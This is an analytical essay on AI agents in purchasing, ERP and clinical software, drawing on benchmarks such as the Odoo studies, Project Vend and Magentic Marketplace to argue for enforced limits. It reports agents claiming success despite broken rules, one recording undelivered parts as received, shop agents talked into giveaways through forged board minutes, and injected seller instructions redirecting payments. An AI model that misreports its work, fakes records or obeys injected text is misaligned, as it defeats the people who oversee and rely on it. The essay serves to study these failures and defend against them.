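### Twenty scenarios in a copy of Odoo

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, April 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty at a fictional company set up in Odoo, a widely used open-source ERP. The agent had a command line, a login for the database and short examples of five kinds of record, but no manual. It had to write scripts to explore the system, as a coding agent does in an unfamiliar program.

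In one task, a customer, TechStart, needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days and has a budget of $12,000. Another customer, DesignHub, needs 30 chairs within 10 days for $9,000. The agent has to decide how to use the stock and what to buy or manufacture. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimize purchasing costs and leave the list price unchanged.

After each run, a program compared the database with a known answer. It scored the agent on whether it met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, followed the policy and linked records correctly, such as each purchase to the sale it served.

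Claude reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as choosing the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice. With more constraints, it first produced plans that worked but cost too much, then plans that broke the constraints. GPT-5's plans were about as good or better, but it made more mistakes in its commands to Odoo and scored lower.

The study is small, and the breakdown doesn't show that a purchasing clerk would do better. The researchers had to combine at least five decisions with at least five constraints to challenge the agents, and many of the resulting tasks were hard for people to solve without a computer.

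### How the agent recognized an American supplier

One task allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo's supplier record has a country code field, but the agent didn't use it. Instead, the agent wrote a script that counted a supplier as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words.

Suppose the database contained these three suppliers:

| Invented supplier | Country in the record | Agent's script | Filter on the country code |
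|---|---|---|---|
| American Office Imports | Germany | Accepts | Rejects |
| Northern Timber | Canada | Accepts | Rejects |
| Hudson Seating | United States | Rejects | Accepts |

The script gets all three wrong, but it runs without an error and returns two suppliers. Odoo accepts a purchase order to either one. A programmer reading the script would probably notice the problem at once, but a purchasing manager would normally see only the finished order.

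In another task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed the damp boards were in a refrigerator, searched for a storage location called "fridge", found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others. An empty search result is valid, so the agent again got no error message.

The agent nearly always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. A misspelled field name raises an exception, which the agent can read and correct, but a policy violation produces no message. They also suggest that training on software leads agents to consider a task finished once the script runs. That is plausible, though they didn't test it.

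Later studies describe the same pattern. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, an agent had to file a ticket listing employees whose contracts would expire before a certain date. The system rejected one value in the form, and the agent corrected it. The run still failed because of a reasoning error that did not show in the agent's fluent final answer.

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) had agents build computer models of factories. Thirty of the models ran but gave wrong answers, so a check that each model could be built and run caught none of them. Eight further checks, including one for items disappearing between machines, flagged 16 of the 30. The researchers wrote those checks already knowing how the models tended to fail, so the checks might do worse on new mistakes.

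### Newer models on 300 tasks

Two members of the Odoo team then built a larger test. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) describes 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo and reports results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent tried every task five times.

| Model and how it used Odoo | Runs that met every constraint | Runs with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, writing code | 59.2% | 36.5% |
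| Claude Opus 4.7, writing code | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5, in a web browser | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in a web browser | 40.1% | 27.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current agents may well do better. The kind of failure will probably change less than the rates. The tested agents mostly failed by breaking explicit rules. When they met all the constraints, their plans came close to the best possible one, averaging 93 out of 100 for decision quality.

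Among failed runs by agents that wrote code, 69% had a timing fault, such as parts arriving too late, and 43% broke a purchasing rule, such as one on price, minimum quantity or margin. Some agents had the right information but did not act on it. For example, GPT-5.5, working in the browser, noted that a supplier would deliver too late and then ordered from it anyway.

*FDE-Bench* (October 2026), which tests agents on planning problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, found something similar. Of 2,646 runs, 548 scored zero, and 430 of those violated a constraint or failed a feasibility check. In one of them, the agent asked about a rule and then did not enforce it.

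### A protocol copied almost correctly

A clinical trial protocol states who may join the trial, what it measures and which tests happen at each visit. Most protocols are long PDF files, and staff have to re-enter the details in the software that runs the trial. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could do this. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and the clinical trial software company Medidata, collected 150 public protocols with a median length of 122 pages and ran nine models in tools such as Claude Code and Codex.

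| What the agent had to extract | Protocols | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for joining the trial | 134 | 87.8% |
| Tables of tests and visits | 37 | 86.8% |
| Disease under study | 40 | 85.0% |
| Objectives of the trial | 89 | 84.9% |
| Measurements used to judge the objectives | 89 | 67.4% |
| Visits, with their type and form of contact | 3 | 23.2% |

The last score is the share of visits that the agent recovered correctly. The other scores also drop when the agent includes entries it should not have.

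Execution failures, in which the agent produced no usable file, made up at most 3.6% of failing runs on any task, excluding GPT-4o, an older model that often failed this way and that Lin and colleagues report separately. They used Claude Opus 5 to find and classify the defects. They count a run as failing if it has even one defect, so the figures describe the kinds of mistakes agents made, not how often their work was useless.

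Inexact copying was the main problem in 88% of the runs that failed on the criteria for joining a trial. One agent changed "≥ 100 meters" to "> 100 meters". If that were the minimum distance in a walking test, a patient who walked exactly 100 meters could no longer join the trial. A computer accepts either sign, so the file still looks valid. Among copies that were otherwise nearly exact, 167 changed a comparison sign and 308 changed a number. The scoring also counted paraphrases as errors, so many of the other copying errors were probably harmless.

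Misreading the table's structure caused 59% of the failing runs on visit tables. If an agent misreads one merged cell, it can assign every later mark on the page to the wrong visit. On visit timelines, wrong concepts and terminology caused 65% of the failing runs. Agents often found the right visits but didn't use the terms of the industry standard they had been told to follow. Three Claude Opus models recovered no visit correctly by this measure. I trust these explanations more than the percentages, which come from only three protocols.

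Some of these problems have practical remedies. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers, written instructions for each task. They instructed it to copy the criteria for joining a trial from the PDF with code instead of retyping them. A new agent session then compared the draft with the protocol and reported errors.

This audit raised the score on eligibility criteria from 72.2% to 82.3%, but the score for identifying the disease under study stayed at 77.5%. The criteria were easier to check because the auditor could compare two texts. Identifying the disease takes more judgment, since a protocol may mention several.

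An ordinary program could do part of the audit by searching the protocol for each copied criterion and flagging any that doesn't appear there word for word. The program would need readable text, but up to 31.5% of the PDFs, depending on the task, contained relevant pages that an agent could read only as images.

### Making the system refuse

If agents respond well to error messages, a company can make policy violations produce them. The rule on American vendors would then work like this:

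1. The purchasing manager defines an American vendor as one whose country code is US.
2. When an agent or employee confirms an order, the ERP looks up the supplier's code.
3. If the code is different, the ERP refuses the order and gives the reason.
4. The agent chooses another supplier or asks a person for help.

ERP systems already check the format of an entry. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) describes fields in SAP's software that accept only codes from a fixed list, and agents that invent a code such as "NORMAL" when the correct one is "NB". Checking against the list can catch an invented code, but not a valid code that is wrong for the order.

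The country filter depends on what the supplier data records and whether it is accurate. A US importer of Chinese chairs would pass, so a company that wants chairs made in America needs another field for the country of manufacture, and someone has to fill it in correctly. The agent must also be unable to edit either field, or it might change a German supplier's country to get an order through.

Rana and Ivanov had to guard against a similar problem. Their agents could enter any price on a purchase order, so an agent could have made its plan look cheaper by typing a lower number. The grading program therefore calculated spending from the suppliers' price lists and ignored the agent's figure.

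A spending limit is easier to enforce because the ERP only has to add up amounts. The limit should cover a period as well as each order. Otherwise, an agent with a $10,000 limit could place two orders for $9,000 each.

Companies can also match the order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay. If the agent ordered 40 chairs, the warehouse received 38 and the supplier billed for 40, the system holds the payment. But if the agent ordered 400 chairs by mistake and the supplier delivered and billed for all 400, this check would miss the error because the three documents would match.

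The match also depends on who records the delivery. In one of Rana and Ivanov's runs, an agent needed parts that could not have arrived yet, so it recorded them as received, and Odoo accepted the entry. If the same agent also processed invoices, the company could pay for parts it didn't have. For this reason, accountants have long assigned ordering, receiving and payment to different people, and the same separation makes sense for agents.

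Neither Odoo study measured how much such refusals would help, because both graded the agents only after they had finished. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, failure messages helped the coding agents only modestly.

### Forty chairs in seven days

Someone could easily program the wrong spending limit for the chair task. The $12,000 is the budget of the customer, TechStart, so it limits the sales price. A $12,000 limit on purchases would let the agent spend all the revenue from the sale. With a 25% margin, the chairs can cost at most 75% of the revenue, or $9,000 if TechStart pays its full budget.

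Suppose the list price is $290 and the company has 30 chairs in stock, which cost $180 each. One supplier delivers in 5 days for $240 a chair, and another in 9 days for $200. The agent could choose either of these plans:

| | Stock goes to TechStart | Stock goes to DesignHub |
|---|---|---|
| TechStart's 40 chairs | 30 from stock, 10 from the fast supplier | 40 from the fast supplier |
| DesignHub's 30 chairs | 30 from the slow supplier | 30 from stock |
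| New purchases | $8,400 | $9,600 |
| Margin on TechStart's order | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| Margin on both orders together | 32.0% | 26.1% |

Both plans meet both deadlines, stay within both customers' budgets and keep the list price. The second plan fails a 25% margin rule applied to each order but passes if the rule applies to the two orders combined. The instruction, "Maintain at least 25% gross margin", could mean either. Someone has to decide which meaning applies before the system can enforce it. Otherwise, the agent chooses one without telling anyone.

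| Requirement | What the ERP can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 chairs | Stock and purchases cover 40 | Whether these are the chairs the customer wanted |
| Within 7 days | The supplier's listed delivery time | Whether the supplier delivers on time |
| At most $12,000 | The total on the sales order | Whether the customer's budget has changed |
| No higher list price | The agent has no right to edit it | Whether the price is still sensible |
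| 25% margin | Sales price and listed costs | Whether the rule covers one order or both |
| Lowest purchasing cost | A planning program compares the options | Whether a better offer exists outside the system |

Unlike the others, the last requirement can't be expressed as a fixed limit. The second plan costs $1,200 more than necessary, but the ERP can detect this only by working out the first plan. Rana and Ivanov used an optimization program that found the best answer in about two seconds per task on average. A company with such a program may not need the agent to plan at all. The agent would turn the customer's request into constraints, run the program and enter the orders, and a person could check the constraints before the orders went out.

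Writing the rules down takes work. Ten ERP specialists spent about 40 hours in total helping Rana and Ivanov define and review 29 types of workflow, and engineers then had to program them. That effort may be worthwhile for orders a company places every day, but less so for an unusual purchase. Rana and Ivanov also left out work that depends on negotiation, a manager's unwritten judgment or facts outside the ERP. A supplier might lower its price if asked, or lie about its delivery date, and a price list wouldn't show either.

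The timing of a rule check also matters. Suppose a company must always keep $50,000 in reserve, and an agent lets the balance fall to $20,000 for an hour before restoring it. Checking only the final balance would miss this, so *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of longer business tasks, checks the steps as well as the result. An ERP that checks each payment could block the one that would break the rule.

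### Practice on copied health records

A company can test an agent on a copy of its ERP system before giving it real orders. The copy runs the same software, so it accepts and rejects the same entries. Researchers have built similar environments for electronic health records, but the best-known one doesn't reject the entries that a real system would reject.

MedAgentBench has 300 physician-written tasks and the de-identified records of about 100 patients. An agent might look up a patient's latest potassium result and, if it is low, order a replacement dose. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) added 15 tasks of this kind because only three of the original 300 required a medication order. A high score on the original tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent prescribes.

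When an agent places an order, MedAgentBench checks that the order is machine-readable and reports success to the agent, but doesn't save the order. Its developers disclosed this and explained that restarting the record system takes about 90 seconds. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same order to two addresses on the actual server. One address created the order and the other rejected it, but MedAgentBench would have reported success for both. The agent therefore doesn't find out when an order would be rejected, which is the kind of feedback that coding agents use best.

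Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical information. One small model, at a setting that allows random variation, produced an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and for all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, a medical code, a recorded value or a dose differed. The models in this study failed most of the tasks, so these rates don't apply to the best agents. GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a later version of MedAgentBench, whose tools write the technical requests for the agent. Still, a hospital could easily repeat each practice case several times and compare the orders, which would reveal differences that a single score would not.

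Newer environments are more realistic. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives each task its own record server, where agents create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) describes another environment, FHIR-AgentEval, which checks what the server contains after the agent finishes. This can catch an order that never arrived or went into the wrong patient's record.

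In these copies, though, no patient receives the treatment. After a real potassium order, a pharmacist may question the dose, a nurse gives it, and a blood test the next morning shows whether it worked. A copy can contain that test result only if someone wrote it in advance, so it is the same whatever the agent ordered. Similarly, the invented suppliers in the copied ERP always deliver on the listed day.

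A copy can also make a mistake look easier to undo than it is. If an agent orders ten times the right dose and corrects the order an hour later, the final record may show only the corrected dose, even though a nurse in a real hospital might already have given the overdose.

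## Agents that buy from and negotiate with others

In a copy of an ERP system, a supplier is a record with a price list, and the price stays the same whatever the agent writes. A real supplier replies, usually wants more money, and gains rights against the company behind the agent once it accepts the agent's order. Researchers have tried agents in small shops and simulated markets where the other side wants a different outcome. Several large companies use narrower systems to negotiate with suppliers.

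### A shop that gave away its stock

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

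Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but the shop lost money. Anthropic shows the overall loss only in a chart. The steepest drop came from cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal. An employee had jokingly asked for one, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost, bought a large batch, and sold the cubes for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked the agent into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soda that costs $15 online, and for a time it told people to pay into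 an account that it had made up.

A program could have prevented some of this by refusing any price below cost, but the discounts are a harder problem. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too ready to agree. That readiness is mostly useful in coding, where the agent works for the person typing. Claude Code's action classifier treats that person's messages as the source of permission. But a shop's agent is negotiating with the customer, and nothing the customer writes should authorize a discount.

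### What the second phase changed

A follow-up with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several other things besides the model:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
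| The agent must research price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| The inventory always shows what the shop paid for an item | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate result |
| The agent can send payment links, so customers pay before it orders | Meant to reduce unpaid orders; no separate result |
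| A second agent makes custom merchandise | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| A supervising agent approves financial decisions | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

The payment links are a simple protection that requires the customer to pay before the shop commits. Coding agents don't need this protection.

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the supervisor. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. The supervisor also mostly changed the form of the giveaways, from discounts to refunds and credits. A limit on the total value the shop could give away would have covered all three.

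This ranking of the changes is largely Anthropic's judgment. The company introduced them gradually, without running a second shop for comparison, and its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Employees then tried other tricks. One engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase. That check didn't cover promises such as the onion contract, which required no payment until January.

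Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop. They got the agent to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In the newspaper's account, one reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions. If the agents learn who is in charge from a conversation, a customer who joins it can change whom they treat as in charge. A coding agent's deny rule doesn't have this weakness, because a program applies it regardless of what anyone tells the agent.

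### Later trials with real money

Andon Labs has since given an agent more freedom. Luna, which runs on a Claude model, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), so it can buy things itself. People still signed the lease and helped with permits, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports, and Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

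Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and it was still losing money in September, according to an SFGATE article relayed by Slashdot. A new shop with a rent of $7,500 a month might lose money under a human manager too, and the founders said they didn't expect a profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more positive account of an agent-run café in Stockholm, but only two weeks after the café started.

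A different experiment, run by Anthropic in December 2025, did include a comparison. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them without anyone approving the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already had.

The company ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and only one run counted. In two runs, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

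People with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to those made by Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap between stronger and weaker agents might be larger when companies are trying to win.

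Anthropic could measure the loss only because it had sold the same bicycle more than once. A company that buys something once has no second price to compare with the first. If its agent pays $27 too much, the goods still arrive, the invoice matches the order, and the log shows a completed purchase. Staged release wouldn't help, because the company may never discover this kind of error.

### The first offer usually wins

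*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger, simulated market, created mainly at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one.

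The customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants an outdoor table and a dish that costs $11 on average. The value is $22, so the customer gains $12 if a restaurant provides both for $10. If the restaurant charges $8 but has no outdoor tables, the customer loses $8.

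When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to one hundred reduced total gains further, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

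The agents also tended to accept the first offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and third offers almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, at 60% against 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, but sellers would learn that replying quickly helps them more than lowering their prices.

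In another experiment, some businesses tried to trick AI agents with descriptions that claimed invented awards or thousands of happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or included instructions to choose them. The injected instructions often redirected all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. Fake awards and reviews also swayed the two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks.

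Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that always took the first offer in some conditions, so a model can resist fraud and still buy badly. Project Vend used the same model for part of its second phase, when customers still talked the agents into bad ideas. Unlike a fixed false claim in a restaurant's description, people in an office can keep trying until something works. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist manipulation better.

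Keeping web pages out of the classifier's input, a defense from coding, works less well for buying agents because they have to read what sellers write to find offers. A separate program can still check the finished order using only the supplier, item, quantity and price.

### Negotiating within fixed limits

Walmart has for years used negotiation software that has much less freedom. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, the company has over 100,000 suppliers, and around 20% of them have standard terms that often nobody negotiates, because buyers' time would cost more than the negotiation saved. Walmart licensed a chatbot from Pactum, a negotiation software company, to make these deals. Fortune (2021) reported the arrangement in April 2021, a few months after a pilot began in Canada.

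The results come from the 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, which a Walmart manager co-wrote. Packative, a company blog about packaging, reports the article's figures. The pilot aimed for agreement with 20% of 89 suppliers and reached it with 64%, or about 57. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, 68% of suppliers agreed. Savings averaged about 3%, and Walmart gained an average of 35 more days to pay.

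At an interest rate of 6%, those 35 days are worth about 0.6% of an invoice, and suppliers bear the cost. The figures also use almost no negotiation as the baseline, so human negotiators might have saved as much if Walmart had been willing to pay for them. About 75% of the suppliers reportedly preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, customers set rules and thresholds before a campaign starts, and the software passes anything outside them to staff. Suppose Walmart lets the software accept discounts from 1% to 4% and payment periods from 15 to 45 days. However well a supplier argues, the software can't give it better terms than a 1% discount and payment in 15 days, so it can't agree to a price increase. Claudius, by contrast, could agree to anything it could put into words. Seymour Cash's rule against margins below 50% was only a message to another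 agent, and the checkout system didn't enforce it.

Fixed limits have a drawback too, because the software can't accept an unusual proposal that would benefit both sides. For example, a supplier told to negotiate on price and payment may have a better product to offer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that suppliers want to compete on more than price, and that new ones often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to put pressure on existing suppliers.

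Companies also differ in whether a person approves the final agreement. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, an article from MIT's logistics research center (CTL), reports that Walmart's software agrees to terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, the software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement.

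### Why an order can't be rolled back

Limits applied before a deal matter more than they do in coding because a deal can't be reverted with version control. An order fails two of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration because the buyer can't restore the earlier state without the seller's help, and the seller has seen the order and may have acted on it.

A buyer can usually withdraw an order until the seller accepts it. Under US sales law, the seller can generally accept by shipping the goods or promising to ship them, and software can send that promise in a second. After that, the buyer can cancel only if the contract or the law allows it, or if the seller agrees. Consumers in the European Union can return most online purchases within 14 days, but businesses generally have no such right.

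A buyer can't escape a contract just because a machine placed the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of it. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts, provided the law attributes the program's action to the person it would bind.

The uniform act lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's program if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This rule could protect a customer who types 400 instead of 40 on a supplier's website, but it doesn't protect a company whose own agent makes that mistake. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom excuses a one-sided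 error unless the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be grossly unfair.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Article 8 then provides a narrow exception. The other side can't rely on the action if

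- the user could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

A supplier has no reason to suspect an order for 400 chairs, so the order would stand. A customer who gets a tungsten cube by showing forged minutes plainly knows that the shop didn't intend the gift. But the shop would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to give a cube away, which would be difficult after a month of free cubes and chips. A company that tolerates its agent's small mistakes may therefore weaken its case when a large one occurs.

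Businesses can agree on different rules in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

Public buyers also have duties to the sellers they reject. EU procurement law requires them to treat bidders equally and to publish the criteria for choosing a winner. For larger contracts, they must generally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing, so that losing bidders can object. US federal law requires open competition for many purchases and bars officials from revealing one bidder's price to another before the award.

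An agent that accepts the first adequate offer may cost a private company some money, but it could expose a city to a legal challenge. Private haggling carries the same legal risk. If the agent tells one bidder that $235 would win the contract, the city has favored that bidder, even if it saves taxpayers money. The ten-day wait does give the city time to notice a mistake before it is bound, which a private buyer has to arrange for itself.

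### Eighty mattresses

Suppose a hotel's agent needs to buy 80 mattresses, which usually cost between $220 and $260 each. An approved supplier offers them for $275 each within a minute. Three hours later, another approved supplier offers them for $240 each, or $19,200 for the order. A website that the hotel has never used advertises them for $210.

The owner has put five barriers into the ordering system, where neither the agent nor a seller can change them:

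| Barrier | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only, with bank details on file | Orders from fake shops; payments to invented accounts | The $210 offer, which would save $2,400 if it is genuine |
| Price between $180 and $260 | The $275 offer; a suspiciously cheap product | Delays when market prices rise |
| Spending cap of $25,000 a month | A mistaken order for 800 mattresses, worth $192,000 | Extra work for a legitimate large purchase |
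| Cooling-off period of 24 hours before an order goes out | Mistakes that somebody notices within a day | Slower delivery; some offers may expire |
| Owner's signature above $10,000 | Mistakes that take knowledge of the hotel to see, such as the wrong size | The owner's time and attention |

The cap has to count what the hotel has promised to pay as well as what it has already paid. Otherwise the agent could sign a contract like the onion one, which costs nothing on the first day. The system should also refuse any contract whose maximum cost it can't calculate.

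The cooling-off period works because it comes before the commitment. For 24 hours, the hotel can cancel a waiting order without asking anyone, so it has real rollback. A right to cancel after the supplier accepts would be less useful and probably more expensive, because the supplier would have to hold 80 mattresses while the hotel decided.

The signature threshold, like a spending limit, should count related orders together. Otherwise, the agent could buy the mattresses in two lots of $9,600 without asking the owner. The threshold must also be high enough to keep requests rare. An owner who sees two a month has time to read them but may still miss a problem, as Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A request that shows the size, quantity, total price and return terms gives the owner more to notice than a button marked "Approve".

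Sellers may also learn the limits. If the $240 supplier discovers that the agent can pay up to $260, it can raise its price to that amount and earn another $1,600 without triggering any barrier. The hotel should therefore keep the range out of the agent's instructions so that the agent can't reveal it.

The barriers also wouldn't correct a preference for the first offer. If the fast supplier had asked $255 instead of $275, its offer would have passed every automatic check, and the owner might well have signed. The hotel would then have paid $1,200 more than necessary. To prevent this, the system could hold an order until three approved suppliers have replied or the 24 hours are over. The agent could collect the other offers during the cooling-off period, so the rule wouldn't have to add any delay.

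## Which features of the work decided the outcome

The hotel's ordering system limits how much a wrong order can cost, but it doesn't check whether 80 mattresses is the right number. Coding agents get much of their protection from tests that find mistakes, so purchasing agents seem able to manage without one of coding's main advantages. The last column of the table gives the feature that best explains each result. These explanations are judgments, because no study has compared the fields directly.

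| Practice and field | Copied or rebuilt | Measured result | Feature that best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action classifier, coding | Built for coding | Blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands; human testers refused 13.6% | A false block usually costs one retry |
| Linter, Kenyan clinics | Rebuilt with a language model | 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes; no clear effect on patients | No program can test a treatment, and results come late |
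| Staged release, Utah renewals | Rebuilt with doctors as reviewers | Agent recommended renewal in about a quarter of the requests that doctors thought needed more attention | Incomplete data |
| Quick updates, medical devices | Rebuilt as a change plan that FDA approves in advance | None | The law decides who may change the product |
| Plan approval, linter and redline, contracts | Partly copied, partly rebuilt | No count of errors caught | No program can tell whether a clause serves the client |
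| Looking up names, court filings | Available, but mostly voluntary | 2,334 court decisions on invented material | Filing doesn't depend on the check |
| Writing and running code, purchasing in Odoo | Copied | Best model met every constraint in 59.2% of runs | The system enforces formats but not company policy |
| Writing and running code, trial protocols | Copied | Best scores from 23.2% to 87.8%, depending on the task | A valid file can contain a wrong value |
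| Approval by a second agent, Anthropic's shop | Rebuilt | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled | Customers wanted a different outcome |
| Fixed limits, Walmart's suppliers | Developed separately | Agreement with 68% of suppliers; savings of about 3% | Limits apply before the commitment |

Comparing pairs of cases that differ mainly in one respect is more informative than ranking these results, because their scales are too different for a ranking to mean much.

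### Why a working check is not enough

Automatic checking protects people reliably only if the work stops when the check fails. A program can look up a package name or a court judgment in about a second. A coding agent is stopped by a package that doesn't exist, but a lawyer can still file a document that cites an invented judgment.

The Odoo trials are a closer comparison because the model and the database stayed the same. Odoo rejected misspelled field names, so the agent could correct them, but it accepted the agent's wrong choices of supplier, which the agent couldn't correct. Nobody has rerun the task with the supplier rule enforced, so it's unclear how many more orders would have been right.

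A safety check that stops the work is less effective when a person can click past it. Clinicians had to acknowledge AI Consult's red alerts, but there was little benefit until Penda added coaching (Korom et al.). A clinician can finish a visit without resolving the alert, whereas a coding agent usually has to fix an error before it can finish the job.

### When limits can replace rollback

Anthropic's shop agent and Walmart's negotiation software both made deals that nobody could simply take back. Walmart's software did better, probably because suppliers couldn't argue with its limits. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's employees tried to trick the agent for fun, and a Walmart manager co-wrote the account of Walmart's results.

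The argument for limits is more convincing than these numbers. A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the mistake, as long as a program can calculate the possible loss beforehand. Prescribing has only partial equivalents of a spending cap. Utah's list excludes opioids, and each renewal lasts at most 90 days, but a patient with low potassium can be harmed within that time.

Software could enforce a limit on contracts too, by blocking the release of a draft if the agent had deleted a liability cap without a lawyer's separate approval. This would have protected the freezer repair company, but only if someone had thought to include that clause in the check.

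Limits also don't prevent ordinary bad deals. A sensible limit would have let Anthropic's agents sell the broken bicycle for either $65 or $38. Limits can replace rollback as protection against very large losses, but somebody still has to find and correct the smaller ones.

### Good data and missing rules

Odoo's supplier records had a country field, so poor data didn't cause the mistake about American suppliers. Ivanov and colleagues also describe agents that looked up margin requirements and delivery times correctly and then ignored them. Another agent split up an employee's vacation even though the policy required consecutive days.

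Rana and Ivanov used the same software for all 300 tasks but made some harder with larger orders, tighter supplies and more manufacturing. Coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 22.3% of the hard ones. All the tasks had well-structured data.

An automatic refusal needs both the relevant data and a rule that the system enforces. The purchasing agent had the data but no enforced rule. Doctronic's renewal agent had a rule to escalate conflicting information, but it lacked the data because it couldn't read blood tests.

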